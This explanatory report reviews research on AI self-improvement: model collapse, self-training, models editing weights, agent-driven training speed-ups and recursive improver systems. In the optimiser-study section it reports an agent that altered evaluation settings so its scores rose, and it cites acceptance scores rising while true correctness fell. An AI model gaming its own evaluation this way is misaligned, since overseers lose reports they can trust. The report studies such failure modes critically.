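Without a good filter, self-training can make a model worse, because a sample of text never perfectly matches the distribution it came from. Suppose a model uses some rare phrase in one text out of 1,000, and it writes 1,000 texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, a successor that matched the sample exactly would never use the phrase, and neither would any model trained on the successor's output. Over many generations, rare things disappear and the text becomes uniform or distorted, which researchers call *model collapse*.

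The best-known demonstration is by Shumailov and colleagues in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church building, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept 10 per cent of the original articles in every round, quality declined only slightly.

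Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out the loss exactly for a simple case. They measure diversity as the probability that two random draws from the model differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N draws from the last one, then on average:

new diversity = (1 − 1/N) × old diversity

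With 100 draws per generation, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left after 100 generations, but with a million draws, almost none is lost. Real language models don't simply copy frequencies, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how much diversity a real model would lose.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the collapse experiments mostly replaced old data with new, whereas new text on the web joins what is already there. They proved that for linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if data accumulates. This is because each new dataset is a smaller share of the total. The tenth dataset makes up a tenth of the data, and its noise adds a hundredth as much to the error as the first dataset's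 did. These contributions follow the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which converges to π²/6, or about 1.64. Their experiments with language models also favored accumulating data over replacing it.

More recently, Zenil and colleagues studied how little original data is enough when a model mixes a share of outside data into each generation. If the share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the initial error still shrinks toward zero, with 1 per cent left after 99 generations. If the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value. The outside share can therefore become tiny as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. This calculation ignores sampling noise, and controlling that noise requires larger samples as the share falls.

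Model collapse therefore looks avoidable for developers who keep their old data, as sensible developers would. But these results concern only how to prevent damage, not how a model could become better than its sources. In the mixing model, the best possible outcome is a model that matches the outside data.

### Can self-training count as improvement without an outside signal?

An argument that first appeared in January 2026, and that Zenil and colleagues have since revised, holds that closed self-training has no tendency to improve anything. It starts from the loss that a successor would have if it trained only on the current model's output. Let Q stand for the current model's probabilities and R for the successor's:

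expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of the current model, measures how unpredictable its text is. The successor can't change this term. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the current model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the successor that minimises the loss is an exact copy. If the current model is right 40 per cent of the time, so is the copy, as with the uninformative verifier. A copy trained on a limited sample will be imperfect, but random deviations are no more likely to make it better than worse.

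The mathematics is simple and correct, but it seems to cover hardly any of the real systems described here. A filter or a reward replaces the goal of imitation with another goal, so the equation no longer applies. Zenil and colleagues accept this. They don't count game-playing systems that learn from their own games as closed, because the rules determine who won, independently of the system. The same is true of a theorem prover with a proof checker, and clearly of *Absolute Zero* with its interpreter.

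They also point out that a system could run without people and still get its signal from measuring instruments, experiments or the running time of a program. Needing an outside signal therefore doesn't rule out improvement "without human design", because the signal doesn't have to come from human judgement.

*R-Zero* is harder to explain. Its Solver learned from votes among its own answers, with no answer key or interpreter, yet it improved on benchmarks that weren't used in its training. It seems a stretch to call the voting rule a signal that people added, since the rule contains no information about any particular problem. The better explanation is that the model's weights already contained the knowledge, but a single attempt often failed to bring it out.

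This is consistent with the revised argument. The data-processing inequality, a theorem, states that no calculation can add information about the world beyond what its inputs contained. But a calculation can make that information usable. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list in which one unknown position holds a 1 and all others hold a 0. With eight positions, it takes three bits of information to identify the right one. Someone with the whole list has all three bits in principle, but after checking only four positions, they have two on average. Checking the rest adds nothing to the list but still tells them something new. Similarly, a model can reason at length, or vote among several of its answers, and then train on the result so that next time it gives the answer immediately.

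So the argument holds for pure imitation, but not as a claim that a model can never improve without outside answers, since the Solver in *R-Zero* did so for a few rounds. The declining quality of its labels suggests that such gains run out. It also points to the separate problem of knowing whether a model has improved at all. The researchers knew that the Solver had improved only because they tested it on problems with known answers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites work in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside standard fell, which a fully closed system could not detect.

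Training efficiency is a favourable case for self-improvement because a test run always provides feedback from outside the model, although a low loss is only part of what developers want.

### Editing the weights directly

In all the methods so far, an optimiser changes the weights. In November 2026 two groups reported that a language model could choose the new values itself. With the right tools, a model can measure weights, change a few and test the effect.

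The first result came from Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT, in a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that tended to repeat itself while reasoning until it ran out of space. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, reports that 93 per cent of the model's answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra examined the model's answers to practice problems and traced the repetition to a direction in two layers, meaning a pattern across the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Astra then changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total, to correct this.

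After the edit, only 33.1 per cent of answers hit the limit, and the score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Scores on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21 to 62.3 per cent.

These gains are large, but the low starting point explains most of them. If only about 7 per cent of answers finish, the score can't be much above 7 per cent, however good the model is at mathematics. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* reports no significant gain when Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself, because ordinary algebra mistakes had no single cause that an edit could remove. The successful experiment let a model use an ability it had already gained in training, but didn't make training more efficient. That session took about 20.3 hours, according to the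 Russian business outlet Инк, and Astra had Python tools and feedback from tests throughout.

It also wasn't self-improvement, since a very large model edited a tiny one. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* notes that the researchers published the edited networks and full logs of the experiments they presented, so the work can at least be checked.

The second group, led from the University of Illinois, had a model edit its own weights. Their preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradients and optimisers. It could run itself 20 times, either to read its internal states or to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same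 problems.

The model usually failed by not finishing, as in the MIT experiment. When the researchers limited its answers to 4,096 tokens, 80.5 per cent hit the limit, but 96 per cent of those that finished were right. In one session the model compared its internal states in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, *u*. It then weakened that direction by 5 per cent in two matrices of an early layer:

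new W = W − 0.05 × uuᵀW

This edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, a small and barely statistically significant gain. Researchers had already published work using the same kind of edit, and the workspace included a ready-made function for it. The model chose the edit's direction, layer and strength.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions under a stricter procedure, in which each edit was tested on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best one raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent by adding 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. This setting affects how quickly those layers forget earlier text. Another edit reached 61.3 per cent, and the third gained only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

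Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, which is true but misleading because the gains did not build on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If the best edit had come first, a worse one would later have replaced it. The three edits happened to arrive from smallest to largest, at +0.5, +4.0 and +6.6 points. The sessions differed only in their random seed, so any order was equally likely, and the edits had a one in six chance of arriving in that order.

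The test before submission was also a rather weak verifier. Both the best edit and the nearly useless one gained 2.5 points on it, with a standard error of 1.2. This may be partly because the test used shorter answers than the final evaluation.

Smaller models in the same family failed. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and most of its code did not run. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights, which broke it, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That may be right, but they analyse only one such session for each smaller model, with slow tests on long answers. Under those conditions the 27-billion version also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in sessions with shorter answers, which left time for more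 tests, and the smaller models had no such sessions.

In a further experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with strong noise, and the copy's accuracy fell from 58.5 per cent to zero. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix because its largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, and accuracy recovered to 33 per cent. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55 per cent, so the changes to the other matrices did some harm. The fault was also easy to find. Weaker noise had barely affected the model, so the researchers had chosen a level that made the damaged weights stand out.

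Each edit that raised accuracy came from a session of a few hours on one chip, and the edited model needs no extra compute per answer. If ordinary post-training needs more compute to achieve the same gain, direct editing would improve training efficiency, at least for faults of this kind. But the preprint mainly compares the edited model with the unedited one. Testing for an efficiency gain would require a comparison with a model trained on the same practice problems using the same amount of compute. The researchers also gave the model the problems, the grading, the tools and a first diagnosis of how its answers failed, and they asked for an edit that would reduce that failure. They recommend that a person confirm every model produced in this way before anyone uses it.

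## Have AI systems made training faster or cheaper?

AI systems have made training faster in several documented cases, nearly always by editing the training code rather than the data or the weights. The savings on complete training runs range from about 1 to 11 per cent at a time. Much larger reported gains, including a 52-fold speed-up, come from tests whose starting code presumably leaves far more room for improvement than a leading company's own code.

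### The experimental loop

Most of these systems repeat the same steps. A language model proposes a change to the training code, a short training job runs with the change, and a script measures the result. If the result beats the previous best, the system keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code.

The people who set up the loop can have the script measure how long training takes to reach a fixed target, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, or the loss after a fixed time. Fixing the time is convenient because every experiment takes equally long, but a lower loss doesn't directly show how much time or compute a change saves. For example, if the old code reaches a loss of 3.30 after 60 minutes and would reach 3.25 after 75, new code that reaches 3.25 in 60 minutes lowers the loss by only 1.5 per cent but cuts the time needed to reach 3.25 by 20 per cent. Calculating the time saved requires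 knowing how long the old code would take to reach 3.25, which many reports leave out.

Automated search for better training methods predates language-model agents. In 2020 Google researchers presented AutoML-Zero, which built small learning programs from basic mathematical operations by random mutation. In 2023 a related search produced Lion, an optimiser that needs less memory than AdamW, the usual choice for language models. These searches needed a huge number of attempts because most random changes to a program break it. A language model's training data includes text about training methods, so more of its proposals are sensible and a search can work with only hundreds of experiments.

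### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known version of the loop is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. His launch text, which Garry's List reproduces, describes about 630 lines of training code that run on a single chip. A person writes instructions in a text file, and the agent edits the training code. Each experiment is a complete training run that lasts exactly five minutes, so the agent can run about 100 overnight.

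Karpathy then used an agent to improve his *nanochat* (2025), an open program for training a small chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The agent tested them on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy applied all of them to a 24-layer model. The training time needed to match GPT-2 on a collection of standard tests fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100 chips, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

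About one experiment in 35 led to a change worth keeping, and these changes each sped up the larger model's training by about 0.6 per cent on average. People may have missed such small gains because looking for them is tedious.

Some of the changes corrected oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal mentions that the attention layers lacked a scaling factor and that one group of weights had no regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. A careful human reader might have noticed both, though Karpathy wrote the program himself and had been working to make it faster.

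When hopechong (2026) shared *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* on a technology forum, one reader objected that most such work reinvents hyperparameter tuning, the automatic adjustment of settings such as the learning rate. Another replied that a language model learns from earlier experiments and can make any change to the code. The missing scaling factor supports the reply, since a tuning program can only adjust settings already in the code.

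A second round cut the training time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and it found new architectural components as well as better settings. Together, the two rounds made training about 1.22 times as fast, but the people who developed those ideas for the speedrun deserve some of the credit for the second gain.

### What an 11 per cent saving is worth

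One way to judge the first round is to ask how long the field normally takes to make the same progress. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 falls each year to about 40 per cent of what it was the year before, which is an improvement of 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the time the agent saved is worth:

52 weeks × ln(2.02 / 1.80) / ln(2.5) ≈ 6.5 weeks

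Two days of automated experiments produced roughly the same improvement as six and a half weeks of Karpathy's trend. The comparison is loose because the trend tracks the dollar cost of training, which fell from $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in early 2026, partly because chips became cheaper and faster. The agent's saving is in hours on the same machine.

The 700-fold GPT-2 trend described earlier has the same yearly rate and is a closer match. METR explains that this estimate measures time on fixed hardware, so it includes gains from using the chips better, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Efficiency counted only in operations improved by a factor of just 1.6 to 1.7 a year. If the agent's whole gain came from using fewer operations, it would equal about 12 weeks of progress at that slower rate, but the published accounts don't separate the gains from fewer operations from the gains from faster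 ones.

People had recently done better on the same program. The best training time on the *nanochat* leaderboard fell from 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026 to 2.02 hours on 4 March, a cut of 34 per cent in five weeks. Most of that cut came from switching to a different dataset, which reduced the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. An agent in the released version of autoresearch could not have made that switch, because it is not allowed to edit the file that prepares the data. This restriction keeps the experiments comparable, but it also rules out the kind of change that had helped most.

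Other groups have since reported similar work. *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) announced in June 2026 that a system from the company Recursive had set records on nanochat, the NanoGPT speedrun and several kernel benchmarks without being adapted to each task. The announcement gives no figures, so the results are hard to assess.

The four speedrun records credited to AI agents are better documented. All four came from systems built specifically for machine-learning research, and METR lists what each one did. Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster improved how kernels read memory. Hiverge worked on communication between chips, among other things, and Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started the model on shorter passages. None of the teams disclosed how much compute its agent used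 to find the improvement.

### AlphaEvolve and Amdahl's law

The clearest example from a frontier model is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of candidate programs, uses Gemini models to alter the promising ones, and scores the results automatically. Novikov and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper that it had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks. This made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders cannot repeat Gemini's training to check them.

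The model that proposed the change and the model that benefited from it are both Gemini models, so this comes close to a model improving its own training. However, people chose the kernel and wrote the test.

A gain of 23 per cent shrank to 1 per cent because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. The general rule is *Amdahl's law*. If a part of a process takes up a share *f* of the total time, and that part becomes *s* times as fast, then:

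overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With *s* = 1.23, speeding up a kernel that took 5 per cent of the training time makes training 1.009 times as fast, a gain of just under 1 per cent. That is close to the reported result, so the kernel's share was probably about 5 per cent. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only 1.05 times as fast.

Improvements to other parts of training can avoid this limit. A better optimiser that reaches the target in 5 per cent fewer steps saves about 5 per cent of the whole run, provided each step takes as long as before. Agents can therefore save more with a small improvement to the optimiser or model architecture than with a larger improvement to a single kernel.

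The law also applies to the work around training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the company began to produce more code with its model Claude. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a research project's time and an agent makes that part ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.6 times as fast, because reviewing, waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next take as long as before.

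### Anthropic's training-code test

The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

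Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. If a program spends 95 of its 100 minutes on something unnecessary, removing it makes the program 20 times as fast. Engineers at a leading company would have removed such waste long before a large training run, so the same model might make their code only a few per cent faster.

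The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code. Models improved very quickly on that measure within a year.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the latest result as superhuman, but it gives a human figure only for four to eight hours of work, and people would presumably get further with more time. If a researcher could keep quadrupling the speed every four to eight hours, a 52-fold speedup would take about 11 to 23 hours. Later gains would be harder to find, so the true figure is probably higher, perhaps much higher. It seems safe to conclude that current models are much better than people at this kind of task when time is short.

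### AlphaLab

Large speed-ups depend on the starting point in other work too. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Morgan Stanley that runs whole research projects. Its agents study the data and the literature, write the code that will score the experiments, and then run up to 50 experiments on four H100 chips. A project takes 12 to 48 hours and costs $150 to $200 in language model fees, plus the cost of the chips.

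In one set of projects, the system wrote kernels for single operations and common combinations of them. When it used GPT-5.2, its correct kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler, the standard automatic tool, and the best was 91 times as fast.

The system's notes explain some of these figures. One problem is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. If both have 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. Scaling each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same result with a million. The notes record speed-ups of 10 to 68 times from this shortcut. They also include advice against attempting convolutions, an operation common in image models, because the agents' kernels ran at only 0.05 to 0.73 times the speed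 of Nvidia's well-tuned library.

The agents gained most where the baseline did unnecessary work and lost on operations that human engineers had already worked hard to optimize, which take up most of the time in large training runs. The average speedup across separate kernels is also a poor predictor of the speedup of a complete program, because by Amdahl's law that depends on how much time each operation takes.

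A second set of projects is closer to the question of training efficiency. The agents had to train a language model with fewer than 100 million weights for 20 minutes on one H100 and get the lowest possible validation loss, measured in bits per byte of text. Hogan and colleagues report in their abstract a loss 22 per cent lower than that of a "single-shot baseline", a training program that GPT-5.2 wrote in one attempt, with one retry. That baseline is very weak, but they also ran a simple keep-or-discard loop like Karpathy's, with the same model and 50 attempts. The loop reached 1.020 bits per byte and the full system reached 0.970, which is only 5 per cent lower.

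Even this result is partly luck. When the researchers ran the full system's experiments five times from the same starting point, the results ranged from 0.964 (best) to 1.020 (worst). The average was 0.994, about 2.5 per cent better than the simple loop, and the worst run only equalled it. The researchers ran the loop only once, so its usual result is unknown.

Without the running notes in which the system records what has worked, it scored 0.994. Hogan and colleagues count this as 2.5 per cent worse than the full system, but it equals the full system's average over the same five runs, so the notes made no measurable difference here. Without the opening phase, in which an agent examines the data and searches the literature, the system scored 1.091, well outside the normal range. This is some evidence that preparation matters, but it comes from one run and doesn't separate the effect of searching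 the literature from that of examining the data.

The choice of model mattered more than any of this. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758 in the same system, while a smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, failed completely. It ran 33 experiments but calculated the loss incorrectly, with results ranging from zero to infinity, and detected the error only after using up its budget.

The simple loop accepts only changes that help immediately, so it can get stuck on a design that no single change improves, even if a very different design would be better. On a traffic-forecasting task, 50 rounds of the loop ended with a slightly worse result than one attempt by the same model.

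### An optimiser study

In another experiment, described in *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) had an agent spend more than 20 hours investigating whether Muon, the optimiser invented in the speedrun, could do better if it used as much memory as AdamW. Muon stores one extra number for every weight, while AdamW stores two. The agent received several chips and an existing test program that trains a model with 124 million weights for 10,000 steps.

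The AI system ran more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time, as instructed. Two changes helped. The first was to normalise the update, bringing its parts to a similar size, before Muon's main calculation. The second was weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Together they lowered perplexity by about 5 per cent compared with Muon and 8 per cent compared with AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 5 per cent fall in perplexity means the loss fell by about 0.05. The researchers don't convert this into steps or compute saved.

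The agent also went beyond its instructions and found a version that needs no extra memory but still lowers perplexity by about 4.8 per cent. The answer to the original question is therefore that the extra memory hardly matters.

It is less clear how much of this is new. About two of the five percentage points come from weight decay, a standard technique that the test program lacked for Muon. The other three come from normalisation, and several research groups had recently tried different forms of it with Muon. The agent found three of these groups' papers and tested two of the methods itself. Zimmer and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee the agent's combination is novel, and they regard it as a direction for further work. Repeat runs with different random seeds confirmed the gain, but only for one architecture and one dataset.

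The researchers also describe a problem with the loop's measuring step. In earlier work, an agent changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, and its scores happened to improve. They now forbid agents to alter the evaluation. In autoresearch, the code that measures the loss is in a file the agent may not edit, which seems safer than a written rule.

### AutoResearch-RL

None of the systems described so far changes the language model's weights during the search. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train the agent on the outcomes of its own experiments, so that it would gradually learn which kinds of change tend to help. The paper reports that the system "outperforms both human experts and greedy LLM baselines". This would be an important result if it were right, because the search itself would improve with practice.

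The evidence for this claim is poor. The "human expert" is the training script that the agent started from, run once for five minutes. It scored 2.847 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 2.681 for the agent after one night. Random search over a list of settings reached 2.791, so beating the script did not require expertise. The other competitor, a simple loop using GPT-4o, scored 2.734. The trained agent used a version of Claude Sonnet 4, so the 2 per cent difference between them could come from the choice of model rather than from the reinforcement learning.

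The preprint is also internally inconsistent. The abstract gives the number of overnight experiments as about 300, but the results list 101. The formula for how much time the system saves by stopping bad runs early gives a factor of 1.52 with the preprint's own inputs, not the stated 1.35. The main reward formula, as written, would reduce the agent's reward whenever the loss improved.

It is also unclear how the researchers could have run the experiment. They say they adjusted Claude Sonnet 4 by adding trainable weights to its attention layers, but that requires access to the model's existing weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The paper also lists "Claude AI" as a contributor employed by DeepMind. The result is best disregarded until somebody reproduces it.

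### How the results compare

The figures in the table measure different things, so the largest number doesn't belong to the most useful result.

| Work | What improved | Reported gain | Scale | Used in a frontier model? | Who set the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, first round | Time to match GPT-2 | 11% less time | Search on 12 layers, result on 24 | Not reported | Karpathy |
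| AlphaEvolve | One kernel | Kernel 23% faster, training 1% shorter | Gemini's own training | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's test | Code that trains a small model | About 52 times as fast | One small model | No, it is a test | Anthropic |
| Hogan and colleagues, kernels | Single operations and short combinations | 4.4 times as fast on average | Benchmark problems | Not reported | The researchers |
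| Hogan and colleagues, pretraining | Loss after 20 minutes | 5% lower than a simple loop | Under 100 million weights | Not reported | The researchers, though agents wrote the scoring code |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Optimiser | 5% lower perplexity than Muon | 124 million weights | Not reported | The researchers |
| Jain and colleagues | Loss after 5 minutes | 6% lower than the starting script (unreliable) | 124 million weights | Not reported | The researchers |
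| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | Training steps | 2% fewer than the human record | 124 million weights | Not reported | The speedrun's organiser |

Companies keep much of this work private, so some may use changes marked "Not reported". But AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent is the only entry for which the developers claim a saving in training a frontier model.

### Do gains on small models carry over to larger ones?

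Agents search on small models because a search takes hundreds of runs, which would cost far too much on large models. But the savings are worth little unless the improvements also work on larger models. Cutting nanochat's training from 2.02 to 1.80 hours saves only around $5 a run, at about $24 an hour for eight H100 chips.

Autoresearch provides the best public evidence that AI systems can make training more efficient. Karpathy reported that the changes found on a 12-layer model all carried over to a 24-layer one and that their benefits added up. Nanochat also makes deeper models wider, so if width grows in proportion to depth, the 24-layer model has about eight times as many weights in its layers. The final model is still tiny. It took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, while a frontier model takes at least 10²⁵, or 250,000 times as many.

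One setting in *nanochat* did not carry over from a small model to a larger one. The program originally processed about half a million tokens before each adjustment of the weights, a number Karpathy had chosen on a 12-layer model. Raising it to a million cut the training time of a 26-layer model from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. An agent that looked only at the small model would have had no reason to make this change. Karpathy therefore accepts changes to the program only if they work at every depth.

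Hardware and the length of the test run can skew a search's results in the same way. The New Guard ran 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop chip with a third of the memory that Karpathy's set-up assumes. Every sophisticated technique made the result worse, and only making the model faster helped. That makes sense because the model trains on so little text in five minutes on a slow chip that processing more text matters more than anything else. In a months-long run, some of the rejected techniques might help.

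Anthropic had a similar problem in research on a different question, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its agents worked on this for a total of 800 hours and did far better on their test problem than two human researchers had done in a week, but the method the agents found did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Some innovations become more valuable with scale, so small experiments can make a method look either better or worse than it would be in a larger model.

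A search saves more compute than it uses only if the run that uses its result is large enough. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours to beat the human record by 2 per cent. If that saving applied in full to a larger run, the run would have to take at least 700,000 chip-hours to save as much compute as the search used. A company that trains on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours, and 2 per cent of that is 480,000, or 34 times what the search used. For a company of that size, the compute used by the search matters much less than the risk that a gain found on a model with 124 million weights disappears in the large run.

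## Does one round of self-improvement make the next round better?

Self-improvement is recursive only if the agents get better at improving themselves from one round to the next. The savings in the previous section don't show this, because agents that never got better at finding savings could have produced all of them.

### A better product or a better improver

Researchers call the part of a system that proposes changes the *improver*. An agent that rewrites its own code is its own improver, but whether the final version does its ordinary job better than the original is still a separate question from whether it is better at producing further improvements.

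A higher score shows that a system got better at its tasks, but not necessarily at improving itself. In *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote notes and instructions for itself while it practised on a benchmark of legal work. Its weights and harness stayed the same. The share of new tasks it passed in full rose from 30 to 55 per cent, so it became much better at the work. The notes may also have made it better at improving itself, but an improver that never changed could have produced the same kind of gain.

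Even accelerating gains don't show that a system has become better at improving itself. Suppose a system gains one point in the first round and eight in the second. Its improver may have become more skilled, or the first round may have fixed a bug that had been hiding the benefit of every other change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove that if each state of the system always comes with the same improver, no number of such runs can distinguish these explanations.

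The experiment that can is a *swap test*. Researchers make two copies of one starting system, S. The original improver works on one copy and the later improver on the other, with the same underlying model, budget and tasks. The researchers then score both results on tasks that played no part in the search:

improver gain = score after the later improver works on S − score after the original improver works on S

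Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a test of this kind on a system called MetaRSI. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, an improver gain of 2.3 points. That gain applies to one starting system and could be larger or smaller for another.

### From proof to testing

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system in 2003 that would never need such a test. His *Gödel machine* is a program that contains a formal description of itself, its surroundings and its goal. It spends part of its time searching for mathematical proofs about its own code, and it makes a change only after proving that:

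expected utility with the change > expected utility without the change

Utility here is a number that measures how well the machine achieves its goal. The proof search is part of the machine's code, so the machine could replace that too, if it first proved that the replacement was worthwhile. A rewrite could therefore make the machine better at improving itself. The guarantee that the rewrite was worthwhile would be only as good as the formal description the machine started from.

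*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no version was feasible until capable language-model agents appeared, and those agents don't prove that their changes will help. To prove that halving the learning rate will lower a model's loss, one would need a mathematical description of the corpus, the chips and the network precise enough to deduce the result. No such description exists, whereas trying the change may take five minutes. Later systems therefore accept a change when it raises a test score. But a test covers only the tasks in it, and a score can rise by luck.

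### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It relies on the fact that an agent that fixes software is itself software, so it can work on its own code. The search starts with one coding agent and builds up an archive of them:

1. The system selects parent agents from the archive.
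2. Each parent edits a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding problems.
4. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Unlike the keep-or-discard loops described earlier, the archive lets a mediocre agent have descendants too, and some of these may eventually outperform the descendants of the current best agent.

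*Beyond Superintelligence* reports that the agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model behind the agents did not change, so the whole gain came from the code around it. The rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive also stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues left changes to them for future work.

Calling this recursive assumes that an agent better at coding problems is also better at rewriting itself. That is plausible, but it doesn't always hold. Researchers working on a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants perform. Their system therefore guides its search by what the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "clade-level metaproductivity". A clade is an agent and all its descendants. For example,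 an agent that solves 30 per cent of problems but whose descendants average 45 would be a better parent than one that solves 40 per cent but whose descendants average 35.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their system with a version whose improver stayed fixed for the whole run. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps. It isn't a swap test, because the two runs soon have different agents, and a later improver may do better only because it has better agents to work on.

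### AIDE²

The most relevant test for AI research comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits programs to raise a score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The inner agent can see a public score as it works, but the outer loop accepts a rewrite only if it raises a private grade, calculated on data the inner agent never sees. All versions of the inner agent get the same dollar budget, so none can win by spending more.

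The outer agent could change only the harness. Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner agent and Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer one throughout. Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven raised the grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749.

The accepted rewrites dealt with familiar engineering problems. The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final one spreads its attempts over five styles of solution, and every five steps continues the best solution in a different style. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run and left more money for further attempts. Some of the new code does nothing useful. One rule, meant to avoid picking a solution that scored well by luck, never changed the agent's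 choice in the later tests.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that the search had not used. The table gives the average scores with standard errors, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
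| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

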